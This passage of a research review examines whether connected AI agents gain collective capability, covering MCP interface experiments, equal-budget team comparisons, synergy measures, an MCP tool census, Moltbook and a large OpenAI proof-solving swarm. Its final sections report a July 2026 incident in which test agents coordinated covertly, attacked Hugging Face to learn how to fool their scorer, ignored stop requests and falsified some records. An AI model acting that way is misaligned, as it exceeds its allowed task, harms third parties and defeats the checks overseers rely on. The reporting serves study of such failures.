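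In the Scale Labs experiment, whether MCP or commands cost more depended on the model and scaffold. Opus 4.8 cost $2.84 per run with MCP and $3.52 with commands, while GPT-5.5 cost $3.51 with MCP and $2.11 with commands. Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scaffolds. Claude Code saves large results to files, but the scaffold they used for GPT-5.5 sent large results to the model again with each new call.

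An interface can use so many tokens that the model can no longer do its tasks. Rai enlarged the catalogue from 42 tools to 200 and then 2,000, and gave Qwen ten tasks at each size. At 200 tools, plain MCP used about 148,000 tokens per task and code about 7,800. At 2,000, the tool descriptions no longer fitted in the model's context, so Qwen failed every task with plain MCP. With code, it looked up tools as it needed them and completed nine out of ten. Both methods used the same servers. Plain MCP failed because it loaded every description in advance, which MCP does not require.

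### Benchmarks that run on MCP

Some researchers now use MCP servers for general tests of agents. MCP-Bench, for example, has 28 servers and includes tasks that combine several of them. Benchmarks like this are useful for ranking models, but every model uses the same protocol, so a rising score cannot show what the protocol contributed. Measuring that requires running the same tasks through a second interface as well.

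*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) changed only the interface, comparing step-by-step tool calls with code on 34 MCP-Bench tasks across ten servers, using GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. Code used fewer tokens and less time, and the savings grew when a task involved more servers. Quality was similar in most cases. But code did worse on some of the four tasks that joined three servers, because the model had to plan for every possibility in advance and sometimes missed one. An agent working step by step could notice an odd result and change course. These are older models and four tasks are very few, but the failures are relevant because tasks that join several servers are where one would look for new abilities.

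### The number of tools

All of these experiments used a fixed set of existing tools. They can show how an interface affects the use of those tools, but they can't test whether a standard encourages people to build more tools by saving them labour, as it is supposed to.

To test this properly, researchers could compare services that adopted MCP with similar ones that did not, as Bernhofen and colleagues did with countries that adopted container shipping, or persuade a group of companies to publish MCP servers at randomly chosen times. They could then count the applications that connected to each service and record what people did with the connections. Without such a test, the evidence on supply has to come from counting the tools people build.

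The experiments are also a poor test of whether a larger stock of tools creates new abilities. Rai's catalogue of 2,000 tools is the largest in these experiments, but all 1,958 extra tools were distractors that no task required, so they could make the agent's work harder but could not make anything new possible.

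## Experiments that compare teams of agents with the same agents working apart

Many researchers compare a team of agents with one agent answering once, which is the easiest baseline to beat. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls. If they score higher, the improvement may come from the nine extra calls rather than the conversation, because a model usually does better when it attempts a problem several times and submits its most common answer than when it answers once.

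*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates the two explanations using one set of published results. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, five debating agents averaged 71.5%, which was 4.5 points higher than the 67.0% average for a single attempt. A majority vote over the same five agents' opening answers, given before any had read the others' work, averaged 74.7%. Debate therefore scored about three points lower than the vote, although it required more computation.

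That paper audits nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt and was also tested against repeated attempts by one model. The repeated attempts did at least as well as the team in 53 of these. This simple control therefore eliminated the team's advantage in a large share of the comparisons, though nine studies are a small sample of a large literature.

Counting model calls also understates what a debate costs, because the agents have to read each other's messages. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and after the first round each reads the latest message from every other agent. If r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the answer takes up, with the question taking up the rest, the debate costs as much as

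KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts. For five agents, two rounds and r = ½, that is 10 + 10 = 20. The fair opponent for this debate is a model with 20 attempts.

The team and the independent agents do not always need exactly equal computation. If the independent agents do as well as the team while using less computation, the conversation did not help. A win for the team is evidence that conversation helped only if the independent agents had at least as much computation.

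### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, turned this kind of equal-budget comparison into a graded test. They count the tokens that a team writes and divide by the average number that one agent writes when it works alone. The result, n, is the number of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for. A team then climbs three levels by beating:

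1. a single agent;
2. a majority vote of n independent agents;
3. pass@n, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts is correct.

Suppose each agent solves a problem with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and a team uses as much compute as four agents. All four agents fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so pass@4, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 76%. Voting, asking a judge or trusting the most confident agent can't produce a right answer when all four are wrong, so even a perfect judge would reach only 76%. A team that gets 80% must therefore have solved some problems through what its members exchanged.

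Researchers cannot calculate pass@n from an average score, because problems differ in difficulty. If agents solve half of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solve the other half, their average is still 30%, but pass@4 is only ½ × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49%, since extra attempts don't help on the problems they never solve. He and colleagues therefore ran large pools of independent agents on every question.

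They count the tokens agents write but not the tokens agents read. This favors teams, because reading other agents' messages is one of the main sources of overhead in working together.

Pass@n is also a stricter standard than many users need. It assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. This is easy for a mathematical proof that a program can check, but hard for a decision about whom to hire. A team that beats the vote but not pass@n may still be the best system to buy, although that result doesn't show that the team can solve anything its members can't solve separately.

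### When every agent has the same information

He et al. tested three established ways of organising a team: a debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that delegates subtasks. They used Qwen models with nine billion parameters and six benchmarks, including science questions, long documents, web research and software repairs. None of the three methods beat a majority vote among separate agents using the same amount of compute on any benchmark. On graduate-level science questions, teams of four agents running larger models scored 90.9% with a message board and 89.9% with a debate, but neither reliably beat a single agent. Pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of n separate attempts answers correctly, was about 95%.

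A larger model that reviewed the small agents' answers and picked one did beat the vote on four of these benchmarks. But this added a stronger component to the system, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of connections.

There is a theoretical reason to expect disappointing results when agents share all their information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. If I(Y;C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y, then

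I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

Processing cannot create information about the answer, though it can lose some. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for teams. If no member holds relevant private information, no protocol for exchanging messages can add to what the members already share.

The theorem describes an ideal reader, though, which language models are not. A summary of a 900-page book contains nothing that the book lacks, yet someone with ten minutes will probably answer questions better from the summary. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that teams can catch up when a context is so long or noisy that a single agent uses it badly, or when the team uses more computation.

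Their experiment gave one agent and five kinds of team the same allowance of thinking tokens, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Answering the questions required linking several facts. With only 100 thinking tokens, neither the agent nor the teams could reason usefully. With any larger allowance, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. The differences were often small. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, while debate, the best kind of team, averaged 38.0%.

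Even here, equal budgets were hard to enforce. The Gemini models tended to stop thinking well before using their full allowance in a single call, while a team's calls added up to more visible thinking. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single Gemini agent to analyse the question for longer, it mostly did better.

Conversation can also make good agents worse, because they sometimes give up correct answers. Suppose that in each round of a debate, 30% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and 10% of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. If 60% start out right, accuracy rises to 0.6 − 0.06 + 0.12 = 66%. If 90% start out right, it falls to 0.9 − 0.09 + 0.03 = 84%. The two effects balance at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and further rounds move the group towards that figure from either side. Real agents respond to how many of their peers agree, which this model of Sajjadi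 Mohammadabadi's leaves out, but it explains how the same debate can help a weak team and harm a strong one. (Agents can also pick up cheating from one another.)

### When each agent holds part of the facts

The results are very different when no agent has all the information. He and colleagues used HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions with three options each. In each decision, the facts that all four agents share point to a wrong option, but the private facts each agent holds, taken together, point to the right one. Psychologists have long used puzzles like these to study human groups, which tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

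The table shows results for four agents running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column gives the difference from pass@n in percentage points.

| How the agents worked | Correct | Cost in independent agents | Against pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | −33.1 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | −1.5 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that facts differ | 84.1% | 11.1 | +10.9 |
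| Forwarding private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | +31.0 |

Agents that debated sent each other conclusions based on partial facts, and the agents that received these conclusions often adopted them. Agents that just forwarded their facts did much better and cost less. By the ladder's standard, this is collective capability, meaning that a connected group succeeds at tasks its best member fails alone.

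However, pass@n is low on these tasks because the experimenters withheld facts from every independent agent. The team's 95.9% is hardly better than the 94.2% that one agent got with all the facts and the same budget. So almost all of the gain came from getting the facts to an agent that could use them, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the group reasoned better than one well-informed member. Sharing facts can still matter a great deal in practice, because companies whose agents communicate over A2A often hold information that they would not hand over in full, and no single agent could collect it all.

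The same caution applies to DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers are spread across a large collection of documents. Each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to open every relevant document. A team in which three agents read and a fourth combined their findings got 93.0%, 76 points above pass@n. But He and colleagues kept only questions that a reader could answer after opening all the relevant documents and that an agent limited to 12 actions usually could not. The comparison therefore shows that dividing the reading helps when no single agent can open every relevant document, but not that a team would beat one agent with 48 actions.

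Splitting the facts among agents gives a team an opportunity to benefit from sharing them, but the team may still fail to do so. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with hidden facts, a debate between agents that each saw part of the evidence beat a pool of independent agents that used fewer resources. But the debate did worse than a control debate in which the messages had mismatched content, and worse than guessing at random among the four options.

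### Agents that organised themselves

He and colleagues also looked for organisation that nobody had designed. On HiddenBench, each of four identical agents could read one message from another agent or give that allowance away. An agent that collected enough allowances could read all the facts and become a hub without being assigned the role.

The 27-billion-parameter agents transferred allowances in 61% of runs and formed a hub in about 35%. Their accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 49.6% for groups that could not make transfers. When the agents had a planning round before they started reading, accuracy rose to 82.2%.

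This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that a useful structure can arise among connected agents. But the group did no better than independent agents could with the same number of tokens. It used as many tokens as about 21 agents working alone, whose pass@n was roughly 80%. The group used many of its tokens to negotiate transfers and wait for the hub. When the experimenters appointed a hub in advance, the group scored 86.3% with about half the tokens.

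The ability to organise also depended heavily on the model. Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, four never formed a hub and one did so in fewer than 5% of runs. Allowing transfers changed the accuracy of these five by less than four points. The sixth model organised successfully, and when it wrote instructions for its own team from the rules alone, before any group had formed, it proposed the same hub. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, groups that followed those instructions reached 87.9% accuracy using about as many resources as nine agents. This suggests that a single agent could work out the arrangement in advance and that the interaction mostly put it into practice.

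Training can make a group better at cooperating. He and colleagues trained nine-billion-parameter agents on their own group's messages, keeping only those that passed an automatic check and using no human-written answers. Over five generations, accuracy on 200 hidden-fact tasks rose from 50.9% to 88.6%. The group went from 15 points below pass@n to 23 points above it, at a little over half the original cost. The final accuracy is somewhat inflated because the experimenters used the same tasks to select each generation.

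In a related run, a single agent with all the facts scored 92.7% before the first round of training and 92.6% after, while the team improved by almost 18 points on tasks its members could already solve alone. So the agents had learned to share information without becoming better individual reasoners. This group-level gain came from deliberate training, which connecting two companies' agents would not provide.

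### Teams that use tools

Most of those tasks end in a short answer. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested teams on longer tasks that required tools. The revised version covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. The arrangements were a single agent, agents whose outputs were joined without comparison or a vote, a team under an orchestrator, a team of debating peers, and a hybrid of the last two. All five had the same tools.

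The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average score, and the range covers the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
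| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

A typical PlanCraft task is to make a stone wall in the game. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could see the inventory. The agents then used their limited budget to talk to each other.

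Financial analysis is easier to divide between agents, because one can study company filings while another reads the news. The average score rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team under an orchestrator. This result is better evidence for the patchwork hypothesis than Tomašev and colleagues' own example of a financial report, because the single agent had the same tools as the team.

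The result would be stronger if the budgets had clearly matched. Kim and colleagues say they equalised reasoning tokens and the maximum number of steps, but their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that teams with an orchestrator used about three times as many tokens as single agents. They also did not compare teams against a majority vote on an equal budget or against pass@n. A single agent given three attempts at the financial analysis tasks might have closed some of the gap.

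### The 45% threshold and the spread of errors

According to Kim and colleagues, once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents helps less and often hurts. This is partly because scores cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that scores 60% cannot improve by 80%. Coordination also uses the same resources whether or not there is much left to gain. When the researchers added two benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

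The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than it sounds. The study's regression includes a term for how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. That term was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for all 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The averages in the table also follow the rule only loosely. Single agents scored well below 45% on web research and command-line jobs, but teams gained little. They scored well above 45% on office tasks, where one kind of team still gained slightly. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to matter more than the single agent's score.

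Another prominent result is that teams without central checking amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote as they worked, and are not counts of wrong answers. The final failure rate averaged 53.4% for single agents, 53.7% for teams with an orchestrator and 63.0% for unchecked teams, which is only about 1.2 times the rate for single agents. The error measure also had no significant effect on performance in the regression, alone or in combination with the number of tools. Central checking probably does help teams finish the job, but much less than one would expect from the 17.2 figure.

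Kim and colleagues' predictive model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations they held back, or 41% with a better measure of each AI model's ability. A version that used only the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so their detailed measures of coordination added very little.

The model was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best of the five for 87% of the held-out configurations. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations, described this as success on 87% of "unseen tasks". The revised paper supports a narrower claim, because the held-out configurations came from benchmarks already in the model's data, and the model predicted scores poorly on a new benchmark.

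Kim and colleagues also varied the orchestrator and the specialists separately, which helps show where a team's ability comes from. On web research, teams with strong specialists and a weak orchestrator beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak specialists in all three model families. So the specialists contributed more to quality on this task, though one benchmark can't show which component makes a system general.

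Shared protocols are meant to connect different companies' agents, but nearly all of these experiments use copies of one model or models from one family. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams, those with an orchestrator did 12.6 points worse on average than teams made entirely of the stronger model. Debating teams did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger member. The study's largest teams also had only nine agents, so its results can't be used to predict the behavior of very large populations, such as the agents on the social network Moltbook.

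### Information that exists only in combination

Comparing scores shows whether a team does better, but not whether its members contribute something jointly. Researchers can test for joint contributions using information theory.

Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end. In one common wiring, the lamp is on if the switches are in different positions and off if they match, a relation engineers call "exclusive or". If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the chance that the lamp is on remains 50% after you see one switch, but seeing both lets you know whether it is on. The two switches together carry one bit of information about the lamp, even though neither carries any alone.

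Researchers call this synergistic information. It differs from redundant information, which several sources each contain, such as two thermometers in the same room, and from unique information, which only one source contains. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the total divides as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

For the lamp, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extends the example to three sources, where all three are needed to learn anything and together they reveal everything. An experimenter who checked such agents one at a time or in pairs would wrongly conclude that they had nothing useful to tell each other.

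The lamp example also shows how synergy relates to pass@n. Suppose two agents each see one switch and have to say whether the lamp is on. Working apart, they can only guess, and if their guesses are independent, at least one is right 75% of the time. If they tell each other what they see, both are right every time.

### The group guessing experiment

Riedl applied this idea to language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In his guessing game, ten agents' numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and no agent knew how many others were playing. If every agent raises its guess after hearing that the sum is too low, the sum overshoots the target, and then every agent lowers its guess again. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

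Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a personality and life story, and in the third, they were also told to think about what the others might do. In one test, he checked whether the group's error in one round predicted its next error better than the sum of the predictions from each member's guess alone. He compared the results with shuffled data so that he would not mistake ordinary patterns over time for synergy.

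The pooled results showed synergy in all three conditions, and other ways of measuring it gave the same result. But the evidence for any single group is weak, because only about 3.5% of groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce.

The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups given this instruction. Adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, which suggests that the agents were adjusting to the group's feedback in similar ways and had not formed a complex three-way arrangement.

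Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs a common direction as well as different roles. In preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

A single agent that controlled the whole sum could halve the remaining range after every hint, so there is little reason to expect a team to outperform one agent on this task, and Riedl did not try to show that it could. The task requires coordination only because the rules divide control among ten agents.

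### What a claim of emergence should have to show

A year later, Riedl and a colleague made the general case in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. People use "synergy" to mean any improvement over one agent, the benefits of extra attempts, or interactions between parts of a single model, which makes their claims hard to compare or refute. The paper proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

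This would be useful because it would rule out a group of agents that all repeat the same correct answer, however impressive the answer. It would also require anyone claiming emergence to name the parts, the outcome and the period over which they measured it.

The paper acknowledges that these choices can change the result, and theory does not settle which ones are right. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate redundancy, and the amount of synergy depends on the formula they choose. A full calculation has too many terms to be practical with six or more sources, so Riedl had to study his groups of ten through pairs, triplets and summary measures. An open network of several hundred agents would be much harder to analyze.

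Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not establish general capability, because synergy concerns one outcome that an investigator has chosen, not a range of tasks. The staircase lamp has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it only turns on and off. A group can also be general with little synergy. Ten copies of a highly general model with the same information may have almost nothing but redundancy, and the group would still be general because each copy is.

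Synergy is not evidence of goals either. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from it and notes that it occurs in very simple systems, such as models of how behaviour spreads through a population. The lamp's wiring fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would work the same way whatever the light was for.

A guessing group might do better. An experimenter could replace three of the ten agents halfway through a game with agents that always name the same number. If the other seven changed their guesses until the sum was right again, the group would be steering towards an outcome despite a disturbance. This would be evidence of collective control, but not of a goal that the group had acquired for itself, because the outcome would still come from the instructions.

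## Observations of deployed tools and large agent populations

Researchers could not learn from their experiments how many tools people build, or what thousands of agents do when they can all reach each other, so they have counted published tools and studied three large groups of agents that were active in 2026.

### A census of MCP tools

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added entries from Smithery, a public registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with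 about nine tools each.

The same model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as a connection to one company's database, or general-purpose, such as control of a web browser. People with degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% on generality.

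| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for particular programs, such as calendars, led the growth at first, but tools that operate a browser or a whole computer later overtook them. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could take actions. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

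Because browser tools are popular, the total number of tools is a poor guide to what agents can reach. An agent with a browser can use a hotel's booking page whether or not the hotel has published an MCP server. One browser tool may therefore make more combinations possible than thousands of narrow tools. Most of those combinations depend on the web's older standards, and MCP only connects the agent to the browser.

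The narrow tools are at least the kind of component the patchwork hypothesis requires. Stein sorted them into 12 broad fields of work, and 84% of servers had tools from only one field. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads.

### Tools that AI helped to write

Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped to write each server, such as a coding agent's signature on a change or a coding agent's settings file. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Some of the rise may come from the spread of coding agents that sign their work, since Claude alone accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. But the method also misses a lot of AI help. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the introductory documents of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged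 only 24 of those 85.

This is a small step towards Drexler's service for making new services. If agents can write tools with little effort, the supply of tools no longer depends on how many programmers want to write them. But Drexler's argument needs a system that fills gaps by itself, and a settings file does not show whether an agent or a person noticed that a tool was missing. Agents that filled gaps themselves might never publish their tools, since they could write a tool for one task and then discard it. Stein expects this kind of census to stop being useful if that happens.

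### What downloads cannot show

Download counts measure installations, not how often tools are called. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine may install the same server each time, while a company that keeps its own copy can use it all year without adding to the count. The figures also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's website. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

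The shares of perception and action tools also depend on the assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. For example, each installation of a browser server with 15 tools that act and five that read adds 15 uses to the action total, even if the agent only reads web pages. The increase from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that people now install servers that let agents act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents do act.

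Many published servers also do not work without repair. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) describes an earlier project, MCPZoo, that collected 64,611 servers and used a team of AI agents to repair them. Even after the repairs, only 37,288 ran well enough to study. Larger counts may therefore also include tools that do not work. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, more than seven times Stein's total. These specifications came from source code, whereas Stein relied on written descriptions, so the difference between the totals does not measure growth.

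A count of the tools also cannot show that MCP caused people to build them. Stein's data begin with the protocol's release, and some of these developers would have written the same connections in another form without MCP.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers. Only 37.2% make the model wait for approval before a tool runs, a step that the MCP specification recommends but does not require. In most of the others, the model can call any tool that is switched on, so it could try an unfamiliar combination without anyone approving it first. Researchers could use the applications' logs to check whether agents often do this and whether anything useful comes of it. About 91% of the applications keep logs, but these belong to whoever runs the applications, and no census has collected them.

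### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It had over two million agents by April 2026, running on models from more than one company. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, asked whether this population could do anything a single model could not. They had their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, post problems with known answers on the site.

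The hardest problems were 2,158 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues counted how often at least one comment gave the right answer, and how often the whole thread did when read as a joint effort. They also asked two models the questions directly.

| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 that drew comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
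| Moltbook, at least one correct comment | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| Moltbook, thread as a whole | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The 0.14% score is very weak evidence of how well the agents reason, because no agent commented on 98.4% of the posts. For those questions, Li and colleagues were comparing the models' answers with posts that had no replies. Even if every thread with a comment had reached the right answer, the site would have scored only 1.6%, well below either model.

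The 35 questions that drew comments allow a fairer comparison, but they are too few to support a firm conclusion. The threads got three right, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven. When Li and colleagues reran GPT-5.2 on the same questions for another test, it got three right, the same as the threads. Both models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they could probably have done better. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for an interesting question, and only 3.6% contained correct reasoning.

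An easier task better shows what the agents could do. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. In one problem, agents had to work out a basketball player's total points over four years from comments giving her games per year (40) and points per game (21). The answer was 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. Agents ignored 93 of the posts. They made 12 attempts at the other ten, and 11 of the attempts were correct. The agents that answered may have been better than average, but at least some could combine facts from several sources.

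Li and colleagues also asked agents to continue a sequence of numbers, which takes almost no ability. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments in total. Only six of these gave the correct next number, and most of the rest were spam or off topic. So the agents that did reply often paid little attention to the posts.

The planted posts were not unusual in this. Across the site, popular posts attracted more replies, but conversations rarely went beyond one round. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and their interactions. Moltbook has many agents but little interaction, so it is a fair test of numbers alone, and its size produced no collective intelligence. It cannot show what two million agents would do if they had a reason to work together.

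### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI gave its agents such a reason in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

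About 10,000 agents, all running one unreleased model, worked on the problem at the same time. They could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message each other. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into a form that Lean could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

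The company's researchers directed the work closely, though not step by step. They began with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones, and split the agents into groups that could talk only among themselves. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof.

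The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while they worked on Navier–Stokes. On average, an agent wrote roughly 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for each message it sent. Together, the 10,000 agents still sent hundreds of messages a minute.

In this run, a very large group of agents worked on one hard problem for days and solved it. It is unclear how much the messages helped, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with agents working separately on the same budget. Pass@n would be a fair standard for that comparison, since Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Given the Euler result, a much smaller group might also have been enough.

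A dispute over credit makes the group's contribution harder to judge. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same family of problems, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, while an OpenAI mathematician said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently, with a totally different method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

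### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Two months earlier, another large group of OpenAI's agents had worked together without permission. On 7 July 2026, the company began running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but many found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software. Some used these messages to plan an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

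Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period up to 13 July. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined.

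ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by a shortcut, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. They therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the text they had.

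The agents went to Hugging Face in search of information about the scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part for that reason, but most carried on.

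### How the agents organised themselves

The first message on the board was a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent passed on its notes. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that accepted these assignments often delegated parts of the work. Other agents later took over similar roles in the attack on Hugging Face.

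The agents also developed rules for working together, such as fixed words for claiming a job, pausing shared work or objecting to a plan. When the main list of messages grew too long, one agent set up a personal mailbox, and others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is learning about the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its work and shut down, so a lone agent could never learn what the scorer did and then act on it. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach those still running. Some agents took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks. One had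 a very large budget left and hesitated to give it up, but the others persuaded it.

This is better evidence of collective capability than anything on Moltbook, but the group was far from efficient. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. The group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. OpenAI says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

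The investigators had over a thousand very long records, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. Some records were also incomplete, and about 7% contained entries that the original agents had deliberately falsified, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, more so than the accounts of what particular agents intended.

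### Whose aim the group pursued

The goal of fooling the scorer was not in any agent's instructions, which limited the agents to the specified weakness. The goal also outlasted individual agents, since a successor continued the founder's work. By the criteria for emergent agency, the July group is therefore a more serious candidate than a pipeline or a market.

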